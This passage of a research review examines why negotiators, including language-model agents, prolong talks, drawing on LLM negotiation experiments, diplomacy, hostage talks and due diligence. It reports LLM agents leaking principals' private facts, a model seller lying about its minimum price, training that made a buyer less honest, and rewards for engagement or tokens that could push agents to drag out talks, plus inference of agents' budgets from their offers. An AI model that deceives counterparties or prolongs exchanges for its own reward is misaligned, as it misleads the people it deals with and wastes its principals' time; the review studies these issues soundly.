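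The deadline helped the side that could make the last offer, though far less than the theory predicts. On a surplus of 10, moving from no deadline to a one-minute deadline would be worth about 1.1 to that side. In the one-minute games, 87.5% of agreements came in the last ten seconds, and in the three-minute games, 75.6% came in the last twenty.

With a three-minute limit, the last proposal came on average 61 seconds later than with no limit, and responders usually accepted it within a few seconds. This suggests that the proposers were causing the delay, and that the participants had not simply run out of time. Curiosity is an unlikely explanation, because both players knew how many tokens there were, they could communicate only through their moves, and they changed partners at random after each game.

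The effect was stronger in a version where responders competed, because the proposer could abandon the first and turn to a second. The average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute one, falling to 7.07 in the last five games with the deadline. Acceptances also came later as the games went on, so the proposers seem to have learned to use the deadline.

### Agents that lose track of time

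A deadline can influence an agent's timing only if the agent knows roughly how much time is left. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a negotiation in which one party loses track of time. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps making the offer it likes best and considers giving way only in the final period. The responder can't tell whether that period has come, so it sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses. The deal can therefore come late even though neither side gains from talking. The responder's confusion also gives it bargaining power, because the proposer can't count on it to accept a poor offer.

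Language-model agents may literally lose track of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract covering terms such as salary, bonus and holidays. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. The researchers told some pairs the limit only at the start and told others the remaining time at every turn.

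Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they knew only the overall limit and in 97 of 300 (32%) when they had a running countdown. They used about the same number of words in both conditions and made offers worth about the same, but the odds that an agent accepted an offer of a given value were more than six times as high with the countdown.

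When Sehgal and colleagues limited the agents to between five and nine turns instead of a number of seconds, 98 to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal. The two limits aren't equivalent, because a longer message uses more seconds but no more turns. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the 4% deal rate under the time limit came from agents holding out for better terms or preferring talking to trading.

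In another condition, the agents saw no countdown, only a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The agents reached even more deals in this condition than with the countdown. Apparently, they had trouble turning time pressure into a decision to accept, as well as estimating how much time had passed.

The remedy also depends on the model. In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues instructed agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move, and compared them with new runs of the original conditions:

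| Share of negotiations ending in a deal | Told the limit once | Told to track time | Shown a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten model configurations in the main experiment. Some of the others closed too few deals under any condition for the comparison to be informative. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message, so it ran out of time after a few turns. With reasoning off, it made a deal in about 31% of negotiations whether or not it saw a countdown.

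### Tests that separate the motives

A tester who controls the seller can change one condition at a time and watch how the buyer responds. The table uses the buyers from the start of this section, with δ = 0.9 and a deadline after five more rounds. The price starts at 14 and falls by 0.50 a round, except in the last row.

| Change | Price-only | Values content | Counts messages | Deadline-driven |
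|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.00 at once | 13.00 after 2 rounds | 11.50 after 5 | 11.50 after 5 |
| Seller discloses everything at the start | 14.00 at once | 14.00 at once | 11.50 after 5 | 11.50 after 5 |
| Seller replies with filler | 14.00 at once | 14.00 at once | 11.50 after 5 | 11.50 after 5 |
| Deadline moves to 10 rounds | 14.00 at once | 13.00 after 2 | 10.50 after 7 | 10.00 after 8 |
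| Seller lowers the price in silence | 14.00 at once | 14.00 at once | 14.00 at once | 11.50 after 5 |
| Seller offers 10 at once | Accepts | Accepts if g ≤ 1 | Accepts if g ≤ 1 | Accepts |

Disclosure and filler both identify the buyer that values content. But a buyer that is slow to recognise filler may continue for several rounds in the hope of a useful answer, while full disclosure removes that hope immediately.

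If the seller proves that its reserve price is 10, even a buyer that cares only about price may reject 14 and bargain harder, and the tester could mistake this for an attempt to prolong the talks. The test works better if the seller discloses information that could help the buyer only in later deals, and if the sequence of prices is fixed in advance so that the buyer can't improve it by asking questions.

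Changing the deadline separates the message-counting buyer from the deadline-driven one less clearly than a silent seller does. Both buyers run to the end of a five-round negotiation, and both continue for longer if they have ten rounds. If the seller is silent, the deadline-driven buyer would still wait, as would a patient buyer who cares only about price. The silent-seller test therefore separates a desire for messages from every motive that depends only on price and time.

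The last test offers the buyer the best price it could get. If the buyer believes no lower price is available and still wants to keep talking, it must value something other than the price. But a buyer that accepts may still value talking. With δ = 0.9, a buyer that gains 0.50 from each round accepts, because its gain is below the previous section's threshold of 1.

The offer of 10 is more revealing when the buyer is a fast program. With δ = 0.999, even a price-only buyer waits for each cut of 0.50, so most rows of the table no longer distinguish it from the others. But a buyer now refuses 10, the best possible price, if it gains more than 0.01 from another message. A buyer that gains 0.50 would therefore refuse the offer, while a price-only buyer would still accept it.

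These predictions assume that the buyer follows its stopping rule, which language models often fail to do. The agents in the second section that kept searching after judging the results useless would look like message-counters in the filler test, whatever they valued. A tester should therefore first show the agent a clock or give it a fixed number of turns. If the agent then closes its deals, it probably delayed earlier because it timed the talks poorly, not because of what it valued.

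One negotiation is also too few to identify a motive, because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next. Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each condition and time limit, and the results still shifted between batches. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the countdown condition produced deals in 32% of negotiations at first, then in 23% and 24% several months later. The researchers therefore compared each change only with control runs from the same batch.

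## Language-model negotiators: how long they talk, what they reveal and what they gain

Several recent experiments with language models differ from the tests just described in whether the agents can talk, what they know, or how many messages they may send. The researchers had other purposes, but their results help explain why these agents take as long as they do.

### Rounds beyond the theoretical minimum

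In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain over a supply contract. A seller that makes a product for 30 a unit negotiates with a shop that sells it for 60, and they must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The shop expects to sell about 80 units or about 40, and only the shop knows which. In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself for at most ten rounds, and the prompt gave both sides' discount factors.

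Theory predicts a quick deal. If the shop makes the first offer, it can settle in the first round with a proposal that reveals its true demand. If the seller makes the first offer, it should propose a contract that only a high-demand shop will accept, then settle with a low-demand shop in the second round, much as the seller in the first section asked for 12.80 and then 12. Theory predicts an average of 1.25 rounds, but the models took 2.98. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting, but only 66.2% after discounting.

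| Condition | Rounds in theory | Rounds taken |
|---|---|---|
| Shop opens | 1.00 | 2.97 |
| Seller opens | 1.50 | 2.99 |
| Weakest models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Numerical offers only, no conversation | 1.25 | 3.15 |
| Both discount factors 0.9 | 1.25 | 3.39 |
| No discounting in the prompt | – | 4.02 |

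Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to rules of thumb. Sellers that opened did not try to separate high-demand shops from low-demand ones. They proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between 40 and 80, which suits neither. But rules of thumb can't be the whole explanation, because shops that opened proposed close to what theory prescribes, 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, and their talks exceeded the predicted length by more than those that sellers opened. Haggling over the payment probably prolonged them.

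Longer haggling can be worthwhile. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the two models swapped roles, and the seller's profit was 931 rather than 680. Some of the extra rounds also seem to substitute for reasoning, since giving GPT-5.2 more computation to reason with shortened its talks without significantly changing how the two sides split the surplus.

The agents could behave this way without valuing talk for its own sake, and the results without conversation are evidence that they don't value it. The message-counting buyer in the previous section had no reason to wait for a silent seller, yet these agents took slightly longer when they couldn't converse. This evidence isn't decisive, because an offer also counts as a message in the model of Buron and colleagues.

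Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran something close to the disclosure test in *Used Car Salesbots?*. Their agents traded cheap groceries over up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and the seller sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. In one condition, both agents knew both reserve prices. In another, each agent knew its own reserve price and only a range for the other's.

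| Average rounds to a deal | Both reserve prices known | Only its own known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.75 | 4.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.61 | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.77 | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | 2.29 |

The averages across the five models are 3.92 and 4.00 rounds. Agents that were talking mainly to discover a reserve price should have settled much sooner when they already knew it. Agents that counted messages would have continued in both conditions, so the result provides little evidence about them. Caring only about price could also explain the length of the talks, because there was no penalty for delay before the sixth round, and an agent that knows the other side's reserve price still doesn't know how stubborn that side will be.

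### When researchers change the message limit

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in negotiations limited to two, four or six messages. A buyer and a seller alternated price offers, and the last message could only accept or reject, so with a limit of two the opener made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

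If both sides know the reserve prices, care only about the price and lose nothing by waiting, theory predicts the same split at every message limit. With six messages, the side that opens also makes the last offer, in the fifth message, so it can wait until then and claim the whole surplus. GPT-5.1 followed this prediction when the limit was two messages. In the running example, its average price would be 19.73 when the seller opened and 10.04 when the buyer did. With six messages, the prices would be 17.45 and 13.26. Most of the models divided the surplus more evenly when they had more messages, but Grok 4.7 did not. Its prices with six messages would be 19.87 and 11.74.

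GPT-5.1's negotiations also show that information can prolong talks even when the agent isn't trying to learn. When it knew both reserve prices, 56.7% of its six-message negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 16.7% when it knew only whether a profitable deal existed. In about three quarters of the last offers it made knowing both prices, it demanded a larger share than before. A buyer that wanted to learn would have stopped sooner after full disclosure, but an agent that wants a better price has reason to continue because the other side cannot counter the last offer.

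Messages are more useful when the agents start with less information. In a second game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's total gains, as a share of the maximum, by 30.6 percentage points when each agent knew only its own values, but by 2.8 points when both knew everything. Erdogan and colleagues set the limits, so these results measure how much the pair can gain from longer talks, not how much either agent wants them.

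### Reading a reserve price from two offers

Whatever an agent's reason for continuing, its offers give information to the other side. In the first section, a seller needed three offers to work out both the shape of the buyer's concession curve and the buyer's reserve price. If it already knows the exponent α and the last round T, two are enough. Rearranging the concession formula gives

reserve price = first offer + (offer(t) − first offer) · (T/t)^α.

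The buyer that opens at 8, with T = 10 and α = 2, offers 9.08 after three rounds. The seller calculates 8 + 1.08 × 11.11 = 20.

Real offers seldom lie exactly on a curve, and the factor (T/t)^α multiplies any deviation. If the later offer is 0.10 away from the curve, the seller's estimate of the reserve price is wrong by:

| Rounds passed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer concedes late (α = 2) | 10.00 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
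| Buyer concedes evenly (α = 1) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Buyer concedes early (α = 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

A seller that wants to know the buyer's limit has a reason to prolong the talks, especially when the buyer concedes late, because a buyer that concedes early reveals its limit almost at once.

An observer can estimate an agent's budget from its offers without knowing the exact formula behind them. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys health insurance for a user with a budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 0.4 times the first. If the increases keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones add up to about $67, which gives an estimated budget of about $3,017.

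Rani then measured how accurately programs can make such inferences. The test used 3,000 synthetic negotiations that followed a concession curve, with private limits spread evenly between $2,000 and $8,000. Three common types of prediction program learned from past negotiations and estimated the limits in new ones. Their estimates were within $300 of the true limit, or 5% of the range, in 81.7% to 83.3% of cases. Guessing the middle of the range every time would be that close in about 10% of cases.

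These figures probably overstate what an opponent could learn in time to use it. The programs had access to the whole record, including the final price, which averaged 89% of the private limit. That price is a strong clue to the limit, but it is set only when the deal is done, so it can help only in a later deal. But the programs did not take part in the talks. An opponent that chose its own offers to probe for the limit might learn more, and Rani leaves that case to future work.

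The negotiators in this test were also formulas, not language models, but language models may be predictable enough for a similar attack. In the TERMS-Bench experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that each of 13 models kept its own style of concession against six kinds of simulated opponent. An opponent that recognised the model could perhaps learn its usual pattern of concessions in advance. Rani proposes randomly varying the offers as a defence, which would make this harder.

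### What agents disclose in words

Language models also reveal private facts in conversation. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 tasks in which three to seven agents have ten rounds to agree on a joint plan, such as how to add renewable energy to a power grid. Each agent has private facts that affect what it can accept. After each negotiation, GPT-5 judged from the transcript which of these facts a reader could infer, in full or in part.

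| Share of private facts leaked | Agent has to judge what is private | Prompt forbids disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most leaks were hints. With the explicit prohibition, GPT-5 disclosed 5% of its private facts in full and hinted at another 20%.

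The models leaked more information as the rounds went on. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had given away much of what they would reveal by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick tended to leak later. A limit on the number of rounds would therefore do more to protect the models that leak later.

Few of these negotiations succeeded. GPT-4 had the highest agreement rate, at 13.5%, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached an agreement. But the agents still revealed many private facts, so an agent that had joined only to collect information would have done well.

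All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks reward cooperation. Newer models that bargain over a price seem more guarded. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the honesty of agents that knew both reserve prices when the other side knew only its own. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies, through 1 for misleading but technically true statements, to 4 for full helpfulness against the agent's own interest. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. An agent that prolongs talks with such an opponent will hear more claims, but it may learn more from the opponent's offers than from those claims.

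### What agents infer about the other side

More rounds help a negotiator learn only if it can interpret what happens in them. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined error in every leading model's stated beliefs about its opponent stayed level or rose over ten rounds. Errors about the opponent's stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) contributed the most. Selection may explain some of the rise, since only talks still without a deal reach the later rounds.

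Informative language didn't help the agents either. Zhang and colleagues compared opponents whose wording reflected their stance with opponents whose wording revealed little about it. All 13 models won less surplus against the more informative opponents. On a surplus of 10, the loss would range from 0.09 for GPT-5.4 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. According to the researchers, friendly wording led the agents to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining brittle.

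### Whether the information pays

Inferring the other side's priorities is only part of the difficulty. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, covering ten terms such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one or both copies received a ranked list of the other's priorities, along with advice on how to exploit it. Each condition had 100 trials. The table gives each side's average result, where 0 is its walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

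| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones by 0.044. This loss is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be chance, but the results show no sign of the gain that theory predicts. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen3-235B, the seller lost only 0.016 and the buyer gained 0.070.

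In their reasoning, the sellers identified the buyer's priorities early and mostly correctly, but they then moved their offers toward what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. The final price depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. This didn't make the agreements more efficient, and the share of informed pairs that failed to reach a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

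(The length of these talks reveals little about the agents' motives, because the prompt told them to discuss their preferences in the early turns and to propose a complete deal from the sixth.)

The reversal was larger in the grocery trades of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, and it appeared in all five models. The buyer won between 58% and 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both reserve prices, and the seller won between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them. The agents seem to have been bolder when they knew less. An agent that knew only a range for the other side's reserve price opened with an offer beyond the true price in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7% when both sides were fully informed. If the buyer in the running example thought that the seller's reserve price could be anything from 5 to 15, it might open at 7 and concede from there, while a buyer that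 knew the reserve price was 10 would probably open higher. The informed agents also conceded more than fully informed pairs did.

This may depend partly on the design. The uninformed agents knew that a profitable deal always existed, so a bold opening was less risky than in an ordinary market. Each model also bargained only against itself.

These results are discouraging for an agent that prolongs talks to learn. The delay is worthwhile only if further messages improve the agent's beliefs, the better beliefs improve its offers, and the better offers gain more than the delay loses. The informed sellers received accurate information for free, yet its value, measured by its effect on their results, was zero or negative.

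The information could still be useful if the agent's owner passed it to a human negotiator or a better program, or saved it for later deals. Cosentino et al. and Miceli-Barone et al. measured only its value to the same agent in a single negotiation.

### Why stronger agents may differ

The quality of the information matters more for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between each agent and a near-optimal strategy would close if the agent knew more. Supplying the correct probabilities for the opponent's type closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Grok 4.20, while revealing the true type closed essentially all of it for both. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either. The stronger models thus used facts much better than probabilities. For them, a hint that raises a probability from 60% to 75% may not help at all, while proof of the reserve price could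 justify several rounds of delay.

Some of the newest models use detailed information to win a larger share. In one set of Erdogan and colleagues' trading games, the second agent had more opportunity to gain at the first agent's expense. Telling GPT-6 Sol agents each other's exact values, instead of only a ranking, raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum but reduced the first agent's by 22.5, leaving the pair worse off overall. With ten kinds of goods to trade, however, exact values increased the total gains of nine of the ten models.

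Training can also teach an agent to use what it knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as a buyer that knew both reserve prices, against a seller that knew only its own. The average price fell by about 45% of the surplus, which would be 4.50 in the running example. With the same buyer in talks where neither side knew the other's reserve price, the price fell by only 12 to 21%. Part of that difference may be because the buyer had trained under the first condition. The trained buyer also scored 0.35 points lower for honesty on the four-point scale.

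### Rewards that could favour long exchanges

The agents in these experiments had instructions to get good terms. An agent could also learn to value talking for its own sake if its training rewarded information, engagement or the number of messages. Researchers have studied such rewards in ordinary conversation, and whether a reward makes conversations longer or shorter depends on what it measures.

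*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a dialogue model that earns a bonus for improving its prediction of what type of user it is talking to. With training, the model learned to ask about the user's type in the first turn. This is evidence of earlier questions but not of longer conversations, which the bonus doesn't reward. If the accuracy of the prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.60, then to 0.90, and stays there, the bonuses are 0.35, 0.30 and zero. Their sum is always the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the model can't earn more by prolonging the conversation once its accuracy stops improving, whereas with a bonus for each question it could earn more by continuing to ask.

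Engagement rewards are closer to message-counting. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) plans a chatbot's replies to maximise a chosen reward, one option being the total length of the user's messages. Users asked more questions in the resulting conversations, which the researchers took as a sign of engagement. The study did not involve negotiation, but in a negotiation the same reward would make an agent gain from every long counter-offer it received, whatever the content, until it accepted a deal.

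Rewarding users' approval need not lengthen replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports on a chat model trained to attract "Love" reactions. Its tone became more cheerful, but its replies were only 2% shorter in the more aggressive version and 1% longer in the moderate one. The researchers had first made sure that the program scoring the replies had little preference for long ones, because models easily learn to exploit such a preference. The result therefore shows that designers can prevent replies from getting longer, but not that replies would stay the same length without this precaution. It also concerns the length of each reply, and a negotiator could prolong talks with many short ones.

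Payment by message or token could create a similar motive, though this argument is only theoretical. A company that charges for each token earns more from longer talks, but this affects the agent's behaviour only if the company trains or instructs the agent to increase that revenue, or selects versions that do. Even a small fee could be enough. The fast program in the previous section would refuse the best possible price if it counted a fee of just over 0.01 per round as its own gain.

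A reward for profit alone can also lengthen talks if it has no penalty for delay. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded the agent with its share of the surplus, or zero if the talks failed, so a deal in the sixth round earned as much as the same deal in the first. Such training could produce an agent that holds out until the end, which an observer might mistake for a preference for talking.

Instructions alone can change the length of talks too. In the supply-contract experiment, lowering the buyer's discount factor in the prompt from 0.9 to 0.4 shortened talks from 3.39 rounds to 2.63. An owner could presumably also tell an agent to collect as much information as possible before settling, without training it.

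No study appears to have measured whether a negotiating language model values information or messages apart from their effect on the price. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model on the same negotiations and giving one copy a small bonus for each message it receives. They could then run the tests from the previous section on both copies.

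## People who negotiate partly to learn

People sometimes negotiate to find something out, and records of their talks go back much further than experiments with software. But these talks usually serve other purposes too, such as gaining time or impressing an audience, so it is hard to tell how much the wish to learn prolongs them.

### Side effects of diplomacy

For *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé drew on diplomatic records and interviews with more than fifty diplomats. He used the term "side-effects" for consequences of talks that are unrelated to reaching an agreement. Min builds on this idea in *Words of War* (2025) and calls talks insincere when at least one side uses them mainly for side effects. Sincere talks can also fail, because the label depends only on the parties' aims.

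Information that a party can still use after the talks fail is also a side effect, but most of Min's examples are side effects of other kinds. In 1948, Israel's delegation at the United Nations helped draft a resolution calling for a negotiated peace, expecting the Arab states to reject it and take the blame. A government with this motive needs an audience, so it would have little use for secret talks.

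A government that wants time can look much like one that wants information. After Chinese troops overran a series of Indian outposts in October 1962, China proposed an agreement. India spent weeks asking for technical clarifications, then renewed the fighting with remobilised troops. Min treats this as stalling. India needed time to remobilise, and would have needed it even if China had answered every question on the first day.

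Negotiators may also be waiting for information from outside the talks. In August 1920, Polish and Soviet diplomats met in Minsk a day after a major offensive began at Warsaw. Both sides wanted to see how the battle went, so each made demands it expected the other to reject.

Police in hostage negotiations come closest to having the motive of an information-seeking agent. Faure (2015) describes the first hours as a phase of active listening, in which the authorities gather intelligence for the later bargaining. Min cites a memoir by the former FBI negotiator Gary Noesner, who found that delay wore down the hostage takers, gave the police time to gather information and let them prepare a complex operation. What the police learn can help them whether the talks succeed or end in an assault. But delay brings all three benefits, so these accounts don't show how long the police would have talked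 for the information alone.

### Talks during wars

*Talking While Fighting* (Min, 2020) records whether the two sides negotiated on each day of every interstate war since 1816. They negotiated on about 17% of war-days, and more often in wars after 1945.

Min explains the silence on the other 83% by arguing that an offer to talk can look like weakness. In December 1877, after losing the fortress town of Plevna to Russia, the Ottoman government asked other powers to help arrange a peace. Five days later, it sent a second note denying that it was approaching them as a defeated state. A government that stays silent for this reason resembles the secretive agent in the third section, which should weigh what negotiating reveals before it starts talking.

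Outside pressure makes opening talks less revealing, because a government can present them as a concession to the international community. Min argues that such pressure produces more talks, both sincere and insincere. Whether they are sincere depends largely on the fighting. If each side has won two of the first four battles, both can still hope that time will help them, so stalling is attractive. If one side has won all four, both have a good idea of how the war will go, and the losing side has more reason to settle.

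This research provides little evidence about learning through talk. The daily records show when governments negotiated but not why, so Min has to infer their motives from circumstances and historical documents. He most closely examines two side effects of negotiating, deflecting political pressure and preparing forces for more fighting. In his theory, governments learn about each other mainly on the battlefield.

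### An experiment with false negotiators

Experimenters can assign negotiators a motive instead of inferring it. In *False Negotiations*, Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013) had 19 pairs of students bargain over a high-tech company's plan to expand a factory. One student in each pair represented the company, which wanted a government grant of $400 million and freedom to hire workers from outside the area. The other represented the government, which wanted to pay less and have the company hire locally. Each pair negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week.

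In ten pairs, the company gained most from an agreement. In the other nine, the researchers told the company's negotiator that the government's negotiator would soon retire and that the successor would offer better terms. These "false" negotiators did best by avoiding a deal without provoking the government to break off talks and turn to a competitor. Nobody told them what tactics to use.

Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine false ones. The company's side also behaved differently:

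| Company negotiator's behaviour, on average | False | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply to a message (minutes) | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Time before the first concrete offer (minutes) | 27.4 | 16.6 |
| Messages about the actual terms | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| References to outside constraints | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Assurances of cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Last grant request ($ million) | 333 | 231 |

Four of the nine false negotiators, but none of the sincere ones, also used an option to appear in the second session as a representative with no power to sign. Some of the four told their partners, untruthfully, that they had no choice.

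The sample is small, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction. Under the usual two-sided tests, the differences in reply times, first offers and last requests would not be statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that false negotiators avoided the actual terms, cited constraints and talked more about cooperation.

Their partners didn't detect that they were insincere. On a five-point scale, the government negotiators rated how much the company wanted no agreement at an average of 2.22 when it was false and 2.00 when it was sincere, too small a difference to be reliable. Only two of the nine who faced a false company broke off the talks, although doing so would have given them a better result than an impasse. But the government negotiators rated false partners worse than sincere ones on all 14 scales of feelings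 and attitudes, such as how frustrating or inflexible they were.

Glozman and colleagues mention that a businessperson might open false negotiations to gather intelligence about a competitor, but their experiment tested only stalling, since participants gained nothing from what they learned. The false negotiators sent half as many messages about the terms, including questions. Someone trying to learn the other side's limits would probably behave differently, because they would have reason to ask more about the terms and to reply quickly enough to keep the answers coming. The signs that identify a staller could therefore fail to identify someone who negotiates to learn.

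### Why a company buyer investigates too long

Before one company completes its purchase of another, it commonly examines the target's accounts, contracts and liabilities. This due diligence is a clearer case of delay for the sake of information. Castaner, Desyllas and colleagues (2023) found that it lasted longer in purchases of private British technology firms when the target had pending patent applications. The effect was larger when the two firms' technologies were further apart and smaller when their businesses were similar, which suggests that buyers were taking time to understand what they were buying. Waiting for the patent office wouldn't explain this pattern, because the office's speed shouldn't depend on who the buyer is.

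In *Due Diligence*, Daley, Geelen and Green (2024) model a sale in which the winning bidder, after the seller accepts its offer, can gather information and choose when to complete the deal. The bidder investigates for longer than would be best for buyer and seller together, and the paper's quantitative results suggest that this distortion is economically significant. Even so, allowing due diligence can increase both the total surplus and the seller's payoff.

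A change to the running example shows how all of this can be true. Suppose the good is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the seller doesn't know which. It is worth 20 to the buyer if sound and 4 if faulty, and the seller's reserve price is still 10. Without an inspection, the good is worth 12 to the buyer on average, so the total gain from a sale is 2, which is the most the seller can gain.

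Now suppose the buyer agrees to pay 16, with the right to inspect the good and walk away. Each inspection takes one round, and δ is 0.9. The first inspection covers the parts where eight out of nine faults occur, and the second covers the rest. A good that passes the first inspection is therefore sound with probability 0.9.

If the buyer then completes the purchase, it expects to gain 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 − 16 = 2.40. If it inspects again and buys only a sound good, it expects to gain 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24, so it inspects again. But the two sides together would expect to gain more if the buyer completed the purchase at once (18.40 − 10 = 8.40) than if it inspected again (0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.10).

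The buyer's interests differ from the pair's because the price is above the seller's reserve price. Buying a faulty good would lose the buyer 12 but the pair only 6, because the seller would make a profit of 6. If the good is sound, waiting another round reduces the buyer's gain of 4 by a tenth and the pair's joint gain of 10 by a tenth, so the buyer loses less than the pair. For the pair as a whole, the buyer therefore gives too much weight to the benefit of another inspection and too little to the harm from delay.

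The right to inspect is still valuable, because the first inspection stops most bad purchases. It is an efficient delay of the kind described in the fourth section. The table shows the average gains, valued at the outset:

| Arrangement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, price of 12 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Price of 16, buyer stops after one inspection | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
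| Price of 16, buyer inspects twice | 1.62 | 2.43 | 4.05 |
| 2 paid at the outset and 11 on completion, one inspection | 1.70 | 2.50 | 4.20 |

At a price of 16, the buyer will inspect twice, but the seller still gains more than it could from any sale without inspection. The buyer agrees to the higher price because it will pay only for a good that has passed inspection.

The terms in the last row remove the excess. The buyer can't recover the 2 paid at the outset, so only the 11 affects whether it inspects again. After one inspection, completing the purchase is then worth 7.40 to the buyer, while a second inspection is worth 7.29. In the working-paper version of their model, Daley and colleagues likewise find that the best contract combines a price due on completion with a payment that doesn't depend on completion. They compare this to the earnest money and break-up fees common in real deals.

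A seller could instead let bidders investigate before they bid. Cusumano and Pieroth (2025) studied an auction in which the seller chooses when to give access to information and wants the highest payoff it can guarantee across all equilibria. They found that giving access before bidding is worse for the seller than giving no access. If the stakes are high enough, the seller does best to let the winner investigate after bidding, with the option to withdraw.

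Too little investigation can also be a mistake. Hennig, Bauer and colleagues argue in *Comprehensive vs. Speed* that a buyer's stock-market returns are highest at an intermediate speed of due diligence, because a thorough check reduces the risk of a failed acquisition but uses resources and delays the benefits.

The buyer in the worked example investigates for too long even though it is a price-only agent. A competitor that bids to see the target's books is an information-seeking agent, and that motive could also defeat a carefully chosen contract. Under the contract in the last row, the buyer prefers completing the deal to a second inspection by only 0.11, so it would inspect again if the findings were worth more than 0.11 to it elsewhere.

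### When software does the talking

Some of this behaviour depends on limits that don't apply to software. A government that opens talks in wartime risks looking weak, partly because such offers are uncommon. A buyer's agent that routinely contacts every seller reveals little by sending one more message. If Min is right that making talks less revealing leads to more talks, both sincere and insincere, cheap negotiating software may have the same effect.

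When an agent runs many negotiations at once, a failed talk is also weaker evidence of its motive. Suppose sellers' reserve prices are spread evenly between 10 and 20, and an agent can discover each one by talking. The lowest reserve price it finds will average 11 among nine sellers and 10.10 among 99. An agent that needs one unit and cares only about the price may therefore talk to 99 sellers and buy from only one. To each of the other 98, it may look like an agent that came only to collect information.

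The excess investigation in the due diligence example may disappear if software can do the checking. With rounds so short that δ is 0.999, the second inspection is worth 0.999 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.99 to the two sides together, more than the 8.40 from completing the deal at once, so the buyer's thoroughness no longer conflicts with their joint interest. Software wouldn't help where the slow part is a laboratory test or a site visit.

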